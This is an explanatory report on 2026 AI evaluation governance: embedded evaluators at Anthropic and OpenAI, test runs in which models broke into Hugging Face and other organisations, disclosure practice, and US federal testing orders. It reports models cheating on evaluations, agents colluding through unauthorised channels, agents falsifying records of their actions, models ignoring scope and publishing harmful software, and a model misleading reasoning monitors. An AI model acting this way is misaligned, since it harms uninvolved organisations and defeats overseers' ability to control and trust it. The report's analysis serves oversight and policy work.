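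METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, so its judgment depended partly on the developer's evidence.

METR also found the cheating somewhat reassuring, because it was easy to see and OpenAI had reported similar incidents, which suggested that OpenAI would probably detect worse misbehaviour. But METR warned that a better-behaved successor might worry it more, since that model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour. In METR's view, tests shortly before release can't determine whether this has happened, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

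### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised them "employee-like access" at his. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a commitment to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that, during negotiations, both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. OpenAI had also set out seven principles for outside assessors. One would give a company time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

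Anthropic announced its terms with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). According to Reuters, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require "narrowly defined redactions", and METR can publicly dispute those redactions without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

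METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in that tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture, through its AI business Faculty, but that partnership is at an early stage.

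OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table gives the main terms, most of which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports, from which OpenAI may request redactions |
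| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards | Versions of the model and records from that run; METR sets its own priorities within the agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

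The assessors embedded at OpenAI can see much less than an employee can. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff.

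Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This protection is useful only if the assessor hears about a problem, and some staff may hesitate to speak. In October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information.

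Mowshowitz welcomes the four assessments but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. If Apollo started as soon as OpenAI announced the programme, its four months would last until March 2027, so it is too early to judge the results.

Anthropic's arrangement has already produced a public report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, assesses how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and quotes Anthropic's explanation that the details could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, since a method for speeding up AI research is about as valuable a secret as an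 AI company can have. But the case also shows that narrowly defined redactions can remove most of the evidence when the evaluator is investigating the trade secret itself.

### Whether evaluators can afford to be frank

Evaluators have a reason to go easy on a company that pays them or controls their future access. Anthropic pays Accenture for its assessment, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

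Nonprofits with their own money have more freedom, but they still need companies to give them access. METR's *Updates* records that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Yet its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* admits that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies and that this affected its judgement. METR set "a relatively high bar" for disputing redactions and offered participating companies a "silent exit option". If that option allowed a company to withdraw without an announcement, as the name suggests, readers would face the same problem as with an unpublished test result.

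Some evidence suggests that unwelcome findings do get published. METR reported GPT-5.6 Sol's record rate of cheating even though OpenAI had to approve the post. In October it published an account of new weaknesses that a METR employee and a Redwood employee found during three weeks of attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its models at work. Evaluators can also refuse to give an opinion. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo declined to provide a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. These examples show that evaluators don't just say what developers want, but nobody outside these organizations can count the criticisms that were never published. It would help if someone other than the developer chose the evaluator.

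When evaluators have only a short time with a model, their tests mostly underestimate what it can do, so the results are least reliable when they suggest that the model lacks a dangerous ability. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reports that METR, after testing OpenAI's o3 in 2025, said it had relatively little time and used only simple tools, and that more effort would probably have raised the scores.

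An evaluator can make a short test more useful by showing how the score changed with effort. The British institute, for example, plots attack steps completed against tokens used. Apollo will list the questions it could not assess at OpenAI. Longer access also helps, but only if the evaluator has enough people to use it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that researchers examining the Hugging Face breach had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.

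Secrecy is the hardest of these problems to solve, because a confidential finding directly reassures only the people who can read it. Developers have reasons for caution besides avoiding embarrassment, including security. In 2026, attackers stole a METR access key for public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

An evaluator can still tell the public what it concluded and how much the conclusion depends on undisclosed evidence. METR did this in November, with a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. METR (2026) read the full version of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and judged whether the redactions were reasonable. The public then has to trust METR's judgement, which is better than trusting only Anthropic's.

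Trust in an evaluator matters more when the evidence is ambiguous. METR says much of the redacted evidence on Anthropic's research had several plausible interpretations, so another competent evaluator might have reached a different conclusion. Anthropic could test this by giving a second team the same access and letting it publish its own conclusion. If the teams agreed, outsiders would have more reason to believe them, even without seeing the evidence.

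## The 2026 tests that reached other organisations' systems

In 2026, AI models under test acted outside their permitted scope and entered the real computer systems of several organisations. Unlike outside evaluators, these organisations had not arranged access to the models with their developers. Someone then had to notice the intrusion, work out whose model was responsible and decide whom to tell.

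### Hugging Face hears from OpenAI

Hugging Face knew about the July break-in a week before OpenAI did. It cut off the intruder on 13 July, after a weekend in which the attack had spread through several of its internal systems. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, the company attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system but could not identify the model. It had reported the attack to law enforcement and was still checking whether the attack had exposed customers' data. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still could not name the culprit.

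OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to a hacking evaluation in which models were misbehaving. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the models had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI machine. Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail of the affair in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

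OpenAI had missed earlier chances to find out. According to its 26 August technical report, an internal team saw in late May that models were using an unauthorised channel and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led responders to the hacking evaluation, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that models had taken control of an internal service. They rebuilt it, told the software's maker about a flaw on 6 July, and let the tests resume on 7 July. By the early hours of 8 July, models were on the internet again.

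The leaders responsible for incidents at OpenAI did not know at the time how much the models had been communicating, so internal reporting failed before OpenAI failed to notify outsiders. A capability drill built around an alert like the one of 27 June could have exposed this weakness with little effort.

### Anthropic searches its records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began its review on 23 July, stopped all hacking evaluations that day, and by 24 July had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. All three involved test environments run by Irregular, the security company that had also tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI. On Monday 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular and began contacting the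 organisations. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six, so occasional spot checks would probably have missed them.

Anthropic's search also overlooked a set of runs that contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff found the runs in August while assembling records for a planned METR review. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no further case as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on both the first scan and Claude recognising the signs of an incident. Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident and the wider search on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

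Irregular also ran the tests in which models from Meta and Google reached outside systems. When several developers use one contractor, a mistake in its test environment can affect them all. The contractor may also be best placed to keep a list of permitted targets and emergency contacts.

During the UK AI Security Institute's test runs of 25 to 28 July, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the internet, which the testers had deliberately allowed it to access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Australian government learned on 10 September of an incident involving its Medicare portal on 18 June, 84 days earlier.

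| Case | Event | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Notice to government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI training runs that used Hugging Face accounts | 13 and 26 May | Staff saw some related activity in late May | – | – | By 26 August |
| OpenAI evaluation that reached Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 13 July, OpenAI on 20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
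| Anthropic's first three organisations | From April | 24 July | Two on 27 July, the third by 9 September | – | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August or soon after | By 9 September | – | 9 September |
| UK institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 | 25–28 July | – | – | The institute is part of government | 4 August |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | – | 10 September | 10 September | – |

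(Dashes mark dates that remain unconfirmed.)

OpenAI and Anthropic told the victims fairly quickly once they understood what had happened. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day, and Anthropic reached two of the three organisations affected in its case after a weekend. Most of the delay came before anyone at either company knew. A legal deadline that runs from discovery would have done little to shorten that delay, and could give a careless company a reason not to look for incidents. In the Australian case, the developer's date of discovery determines how much of the 84 days went on detection and how much on deciding whom to tell.

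### Tests, training and ordinary use

The July break-in, the Claude incidents and the British incident all happened during capability evaluations with some of the models' usual safeguards switched off. The organisations whose systems the models entered had not agreed to take part, so none of these incidents was a red-team exercise against them.

The May activity at OpenAI happened during training. On 13 May, a model that needed a missing file for a training task used a Hugging Face customer's exposed credential to look for it. On 26 May, other models used several such credentials and created material on the site. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting the 26 May activity to the July break-in. But it also says the research model mainly responsible for the break-in was trained during the period when models had unintended internet access and a channel for exchanging messages.

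A rule requiring notice only of evaluations would therefore have missed the earliest contact with Hugging Face. Training and testing can involve the same computers and similar tasks, and a website's owner has no reason to care during which of them a model reached the site. A more useful rule would require notice whenever a capable model runs with tools and without its usual safeguards.

The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents did not involve use by ordinary customers. Both companies say that the protections on their public products would have detected or blocked much of the behaviour. In a letter to Anthropic, the American congressman Greg Casar objects that nobody outside the company can check its claim without the logs (Casar, 2026).

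### What the August reports added

OpenAI's first announcement described models so intent on solving a test that they broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions. Two reports from 26 August, one by OpenAI and one by investigators from METR and Redwood Research, gave a fuller and less comfortable account.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone on its own task, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack. About 95 per cent of those involved were copies of an internal research model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal its answers.

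The difference in motive matters for prevention, because a company that thinks its models were looking for the answers will concentrate on hiding them. Wijk and colleagues point instead to the tasks in the test, ExploitGym. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets can't be exploited in the way the task demands, and agents with impossible tasks had a strong incentive to cheat.

The same estimate changes how to read the ExploitGym scores in system cards. If 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible, a model that does not cheat can score at most 60 to 70 per cent. If OpenAI used a similar mix of tasks, Astra's score of 42.4 per cent would mean it had solved between 61 and 71 per cent of the solvable ones.

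The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the cases they found were small experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Raw logs are the best evidence an outsider can have about a test, provided the model could not edit them.

OpenAI disclosed the missed alerts in its own August report, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) made them its headline. In July, OpenAI had mentioned four accounts on four other services. In the August report, it added that models had taken over a customer's workspace at Modal, a company that rents out computing power, and had used an account at a firm it called Organization 1 for storage. Modal confirmed that its own platform was intact. On 19 July, after losing access to Hugging Face, models also broke into more of OpenAI's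 own research systems.

### What the investigators could not settle

OpenAI decided what the outside investigators would examine, setting the period as 26 June to 13 July and agreeing seven questions with them. (Fortune (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, the dates of nearly all the transcripts.) The events of May, the break-ins of 19 July and OpenAI's own response were out of scope. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims. So the account of who ignored which alert, perhaps the most damaging part, comes from OpenAI alone. A company has little reason to invent such an account, but may have reason to omit more damaging facts.

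The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They state that they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

The investigators did much of their analysis with AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Analysis by a different company's model might have been more reliable, but OpenAI would have had to give a competitor's model access to the private reasoning of its own models.

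OpenAI did not let anyone outside the company run the research model, so the investigators couldn't test whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also did not examine how the behaviour had developed in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. According to The Decoder, METR had argued in July that a thorough inquiry would need the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data. The August team had most of the transcripts and spoke to nine researchers in some depth.

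Anthropic similarly corrected its first report in a later one. In July the company said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the models' tendency to act as their developers intend. It said it had told the models they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. It was also somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped once it identified its target as real.

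By September, Anthropic had re-run that model from various points in the record. The model kept attacking in most of the re-runs, so its good behaviour in the July account may have been luck. Anthropic also concluded that its models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model said. Its description of the damage also changed. The July post mentioned credentials and access to several hundred rows of one organisation's data, while the September post said the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

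Both companies' first reports helped establish who was involved and roughly when, but they were much less reliable about motives and the number of incidents. Waiting for a better account would have left victims uninformed for another month, so reporting quickly and promising a correction seems right, provided the company labels its explanations as provisional.

### How security testers give notice

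Companies have long hired people to break into their computers, and they have established practices for who should know about it. Before a penetration test, the client and testers agree a written scope that lists the systems the testers may attack, the methods they may use and the dates. They also exchange emergency phone numbers so that they can reach someone with the authority to stop the test if a server fails or a defender can't tell the test from a crime.

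When the client rents its computers from a hosting company, that company's rules apply too. Amazon Web Services, for example, lets customers test many of its services without asking, but requires approval for certain kinds of simulated attack. The host has other customers to protect, and a test can look just like an attack to it.

A tester with a valid contract may still lack permission from the owner of the property being tested. In September 2019, two employees of the security company Coalfire entered a courthouse in Dallas County, Iowa, at night. The state's court administration had hired them to do so, but the county owned the building and did not know about the test. The sheriff arrested both men, and prosecutors did not drop the charges until January 2020.

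Banks and their supervisors have a more elaborate arrangement. The Bank of England launched a testing scheme called CBEST in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar one, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Testers study the criminals or governments most likely to attack a particular bank, then imitate their attacks on its live systems, sometimes for months. The supervisor and a small control group inside the bank know about the test, but the bank's defenders don't, because the test is meant to show whether they would notice a real attack.

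If the defenders find the intruders and are about to shut down a payment system or call the police, the control group can step in. Afterwards the testers and defenders review the attack together, and the bank plans how to fix what failed. Since January 2025, European law has required the financial firms that supervisors select to undergo such tests, normally at least every three years.

### What notice would have changed

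Hugging Face had evidence that included the name of an OpenAI machine, and it had gone to law enforcement by 16 July. An official could have matched that evidence to OpenAI's tests if OpenAI had told a government cyber agency, in confidence, that it would run hacking evaluations with safeguards off from 7 July, and had supplied the names of the machines and a phone number that someone would answer at any hour.

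This might have spared Hugging Face several days of wondering who held its credentials. It might also have led OpenAI to stop the evaluation before 19 July, when models broke into more of OpenAI's own systems. The time saved depends on when Hugging Face found the machine's name. It would not have prevented the break-in, which Hugging Face ended without help on 13 July.

A warning to Hugging Face itself would have been more valuable, but before May OpenAI had no obvious reason to send one because it believed its tests were sealed off. It had some reason after the unauthorised internet access in late May, and a strong one after the compromise of 5 July. Notice of the near miss would have been more useful to Hugging Face than a routine announcement that OpenAI tests its models for hacking, which was already widely known.

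In one of the Anthropic cases, the invented company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real organisation's web address. A penetration tester drawing up a written scope would normally check who owns each address. After such a check, Irregular could have chosen another name and would not have needed to warn the real organisation.

Anthropic's instructions also did not say which systems were in scope. The company thought in July that a clear statement would probably have kept Claude off the internet, but the later evidence is mixed. In re-runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. OpenAI's agents had instructions limiting how they could solve their tasks, and some recognised that attacking Hugging Face was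 out of scope but joined in anyway. Evaluators therefore need to enforce the written scope through network restrictions as well as state it in the prompt.

Advance notice could have done the least for the victims of Mythos 5. The model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site's automatic defences removed it about an hour later. One of the systems belonged to a security company that the model had no information about. Nobody could have warned the systems' owners individually, but an agreed contact at the hosting site might have helped to trace them sooner.

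The UK institute was best placed to give notice because it had intended its model to reach the internet. An organisation that plans for this can tell its internet provider and the large hosting companies what to expect. It can also list the addresses the model may visit, block all others, and ask the owners of the listed sites for permission.

For the Australian portal, prompt notice afterwards would have mattered more than advance notice. Organisations often delete detailed logs after 30 or 90 days, so after 84 days a website's operators may be unable to tell what a visitor did or whether anyone else used the same route.

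### Realism and unexpected victims

A confidential call to Hugging Face would not have made the test less realistic, because a capability evaluation measures the model and the call would have given the model no information. Hugging Face's reactions were never meant to be part of the result. Developers may worry more generally that notice makes a test less realistic, and in a bank test that is a serious concern, since the defenders' surprise is part of what the supervisor wants to measure.

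A public register could undermine a test, because a model with internet access might read it, or a later model might learn about the test in training. This is a reason to keep the details confidential until the test is over. Banks already do this when they test their security, keeping the details from their own defenders.

Testers cannot warn a party they do not expect to reach. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model that couldn't find its intended target examined about 9,000 others. No company could notify that many parties before every test, and most of them would ignore the message if it did.

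Some destinations are much easier to predict, however. Models looking for files, code or test materials will tend to visit the few large sites that host them, and OpenAI's models had used Hugging Face for this in May. Developers could keep standing contacts at perhaps a dozen such sites. Many websites already publish a small file, in a format standardised in 2022, with details of where to report a security flaw. AI developers could similarly publish the network addresses their tests use and a phone number for anyone who thinks a model has entered their systems.

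### Lawsuits and investigations

A company that admits its model broke into someone's computers hands evidence to regulators and anyone who wants to sue. By early August, 15 Republican state attorneys general had told OpenAI they were investigating possible breaches of consumer protection law and asked it to preserve its documents. A House subcommittee called on Sam Altman to brief it in person, according to Herald Business.

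The attention did not stop further disclosure. OpenAI published its technical report about three weeks later, and Anthropic disclosed its fourth incident after receiving hostile letters from Congress about the first three. OpenAI had little choice about disclosing the basic facts, because Hugging Face already had evidence pointing to it. Anthropic's case is stronger evidence, because the two organisations it first reached had noticed nothing and it could probably have kept quiet for some time. But these examples can't show how often fear of lawsuits prevents disclosure, because a company that stayed silent would not appear among them.

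Legal risk may affect what a report contains more than whether it is published. OpenAI's lawyers retained outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to help with the investigation. This arrangement is common in the United States, where it can sometimes keep an expert's findings out of court. But in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it a consultant's report on its data breach. A cautious lawyer may conclude from such cases that a company should write down as little as possible.

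The American aviation regulator waives penalties for many unintentional violations, though not for accidents or crimes, if the pilot reports them within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer that reported a near miss such as the one on 5 July, while leaving Hugging Face free to claim compensation for the break-in that followed. It would also give the developer a reason to report while a warning can still help someone.

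### Changes since the summer

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It has since extended the monitoring of models' reasoning to more of its training and testing. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. Under that rule, the on-call staff of 27 June would have had to justify letting the evaluation continue.

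OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This claim is plausible, but the August investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, and METR found new weaknesses in the company's monitoring in October.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that, after the July disclosures, Anthropic paused external hacking evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that it resumed with new requirements for contractors that test such models without safeguards, and moved 150 product engineers mainly to security work. Anthropic also tested its new monitors on the earlier incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but those that review a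 model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's insistence that it was in a simulation misled them too.

Anthropic has given METR wider terms for investigating its incidents than OpenAI gave in August. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, covers records from outside the incident period, and lets employees share confidential information. Anthropic also plans to publish findings about its models' behaviour regularly, with criteria for what it reports and when.

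In his letter of 2 September, Casar asked whether Anthropic had told any government body or affected party about other occasions when its models had left their permitted environment, and whether anyone had noticed odd network traffic before 23 July. He also asked whether Anthropic could now confirm that there had been only three incidents. Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident a week later.

The federal testing framework that officials settled in early August asks companies to supply new models before release. It would not have covered the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never intended to release that model. OpenAI's planned response procedure assigns responsibility for telling affected parties, but only "where appropriate", and the company decides when that is.

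## Federal reporting and testing in the United States

An executive order that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 required companies training the largest AI models to give the federal government their red-team results. The requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president collect information from industry for national defence. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and federal testing has since depended on agreements that companies are, at least formally, free to refuse.

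### What the 2023 order required

The order applied to any company that was training, or intended to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Companies also had to report the location and computing power of any cluster that could theoretically perform more than 10²⁰ calculations a second. A cluster of that size would reach 10²⁶ calculations in about twelve days at full speed, or about a month at a more realistic 40 per cent.

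A company above the training limit had to give the Commerce Department:

- its current and planned training activities, and how it protected them from theft and sabotage
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how they were protected
- the results of its red-team tests, and what it had done to make the model safe

Until the government published guidance on red-teaming, the results had to include any tests the company had run on four dangers: helping non-state groups make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. The interim rule did not require a company to run such tests.

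The duty applied whether or not the company meant to release the model. If it had still been in force in 2026, it would have covered the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in, provided that model's training exceeded the limit.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule that would require companies to report each quarter on training runs and clusters above the limits, including any planned for the next six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would cover plans up to 15 October. The bureau would then send questions, including about red-team results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The proposal resembled military advance notice, except that a company would notify only its own government. The bureau expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies.

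Nobody outside the government knows how much companies reported. The White House announced in January 2024 that it had used the Act to compel developers to share test results, and the bureau later mentioned a pilot survey, but the government did not publish the answers. There may have been few, because by outside estimates, training GPT-4 took only about a fifth of the calculations needed to cross the limit, and few if any models on sale before the revocation had crossed it. However, companies that only planned to cross it also had to report.

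The bureau never finished the rule. AP's *AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry to police itself* concludes that the country is now further from governing AI than it was a few years ago. That is true of federal reporting duties, but even the 2023 system would have told the public little about particular models, because the Defense Production Act generally keeps companies' answers confidential. The public could still read the rules and comment on the draft.

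### Voluntary tests at the Commerce Department

The government's voluntary testing agreements continued after the revocation. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to let the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute test their models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and Google, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, cited these tests as a reason the government did not need coercive powers.

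By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Its staff could examine unreleased models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*.

Few of the results are public. The American and British institutes published a joint report on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024, in addition to the one on OpenAI's o1. In September 2025 CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their tasks. American companies have disclosed other findings about their models. For example, OpenAI described the flaws CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent.

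In June 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others at the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while officials carried out a new executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. Officials also had CAISI remove its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI continued to test models internally.

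The halt was not complete, because CAISI later put its name to the joint assessment of Kimi K3. But that was another Chinese model, and results released mainly for foreign models may not represent all the models tested.

### The order of June 2026

Trump signed the new order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. On 21 May he had rejected an earlier draft that would have made a 90-day review compulsory, according to The Next Web. Section 3 of the final text sets out a voluntary process.

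Officials first develop classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, America's electronic intelligence service, makes that decision after consulting other officials. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access, and the two can choose "trusted partners" who will receive the model early, partly to make critical infrastructure more secure.

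Under its final clause, nothing in section 3 authorises a compulsory licence, clearance or permit for new models. Officials therefore can't cite the section as authority for a licensing system, though Congress could still create one. Just Security, a legal journal, argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed such a system without a statute anyway.

| | October 2023 order | June 2026 order |
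|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ calculations in training, or 10²³ for biological models | Hacking ability above a classified threshold |
| Participation | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| What the government receives | Plans, security measures and test results | Access to the model |
| Timing | From the planning of training onwards | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Dangers tested | Biological weapons, hacking, influence and self-replication | Hacking |

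The law firm Jenner & Block points out in *New AI Executive Order* that earlier federal policy relied on computing power. The new threshold, based on ability, is better in one respect because it measures what the government is worried about. But a company can estimate how much computing power it will use before training starts, while it needs a working model to measure ability, so a government that relies on the new threshold can't get six months' notice. The government gets the model itself, though, so it no longer has to trust the company's own tests.

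The process probably also leaves out many models. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes it as covering certain models whose developers don't release their code. According to Semafor, Politico's sources said it would apply only to American developers' top products. If so, it would not cover an open-weight Chinese model such as Kimi K3.

### Thirty days before which release

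News accounts differ on when the government's 30-day access period ends. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes access for up to 30 days "before release", which most readers would take to mean release to the public. Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' briefings, describes access before release to trusted partners. The order supports Mondaq's account, because the government's access comes "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners".

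Suppose a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 March and to the public on 22 March. Under the order, the government could have the model from 30 January, 51 days before the public. If the 30 days ended with the public release instead, the government would receive the model on 20 February, only nine days before the partners.

The order does not specify how long the partners get early access, so it does not determine how long the public waits. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company could offer the government a week and still comply. Officials later wrote a framework that could contain different terms, but they have not published it.

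### How voluntary the process is

By the end of June, the government had restricted two companies' models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reports that the administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable because of security fears. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed leaks that it would initially release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. OpenAI limited the release under pressure from the administration, according to the risk-intelligence company RANE (2026), and said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

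The foundation, which leans right, considers the order a licensing system in practice, as does the left-leaning Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Just Security expects courts to block any compulsory permit that no statute authorizes, but a company would benefit only if it were willing to sue a government whose contracts and goodwill it may need.

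Informal pressure is also harder for outsiders to inspect than formal licensing. A licensing agency would normally publish its rules and explain its refusals, but the public learned about the restrictions on GPT-5.6 from a leak.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework on schedule at the start of August and discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House on 4 August. That evening, Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies had agreed to the arrangement, but that the public and much of the industry still did not know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*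 (2026).

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. It wanted a quick decision because new models were already going through the review. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that the value of the records "is measured in weeks".

On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of the records, which total 60 pages. The framework and a draft of the executive order take up seven pages each, and the other 46 contain messages telling AI companies which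 trusted partners could have a covered model before its release.

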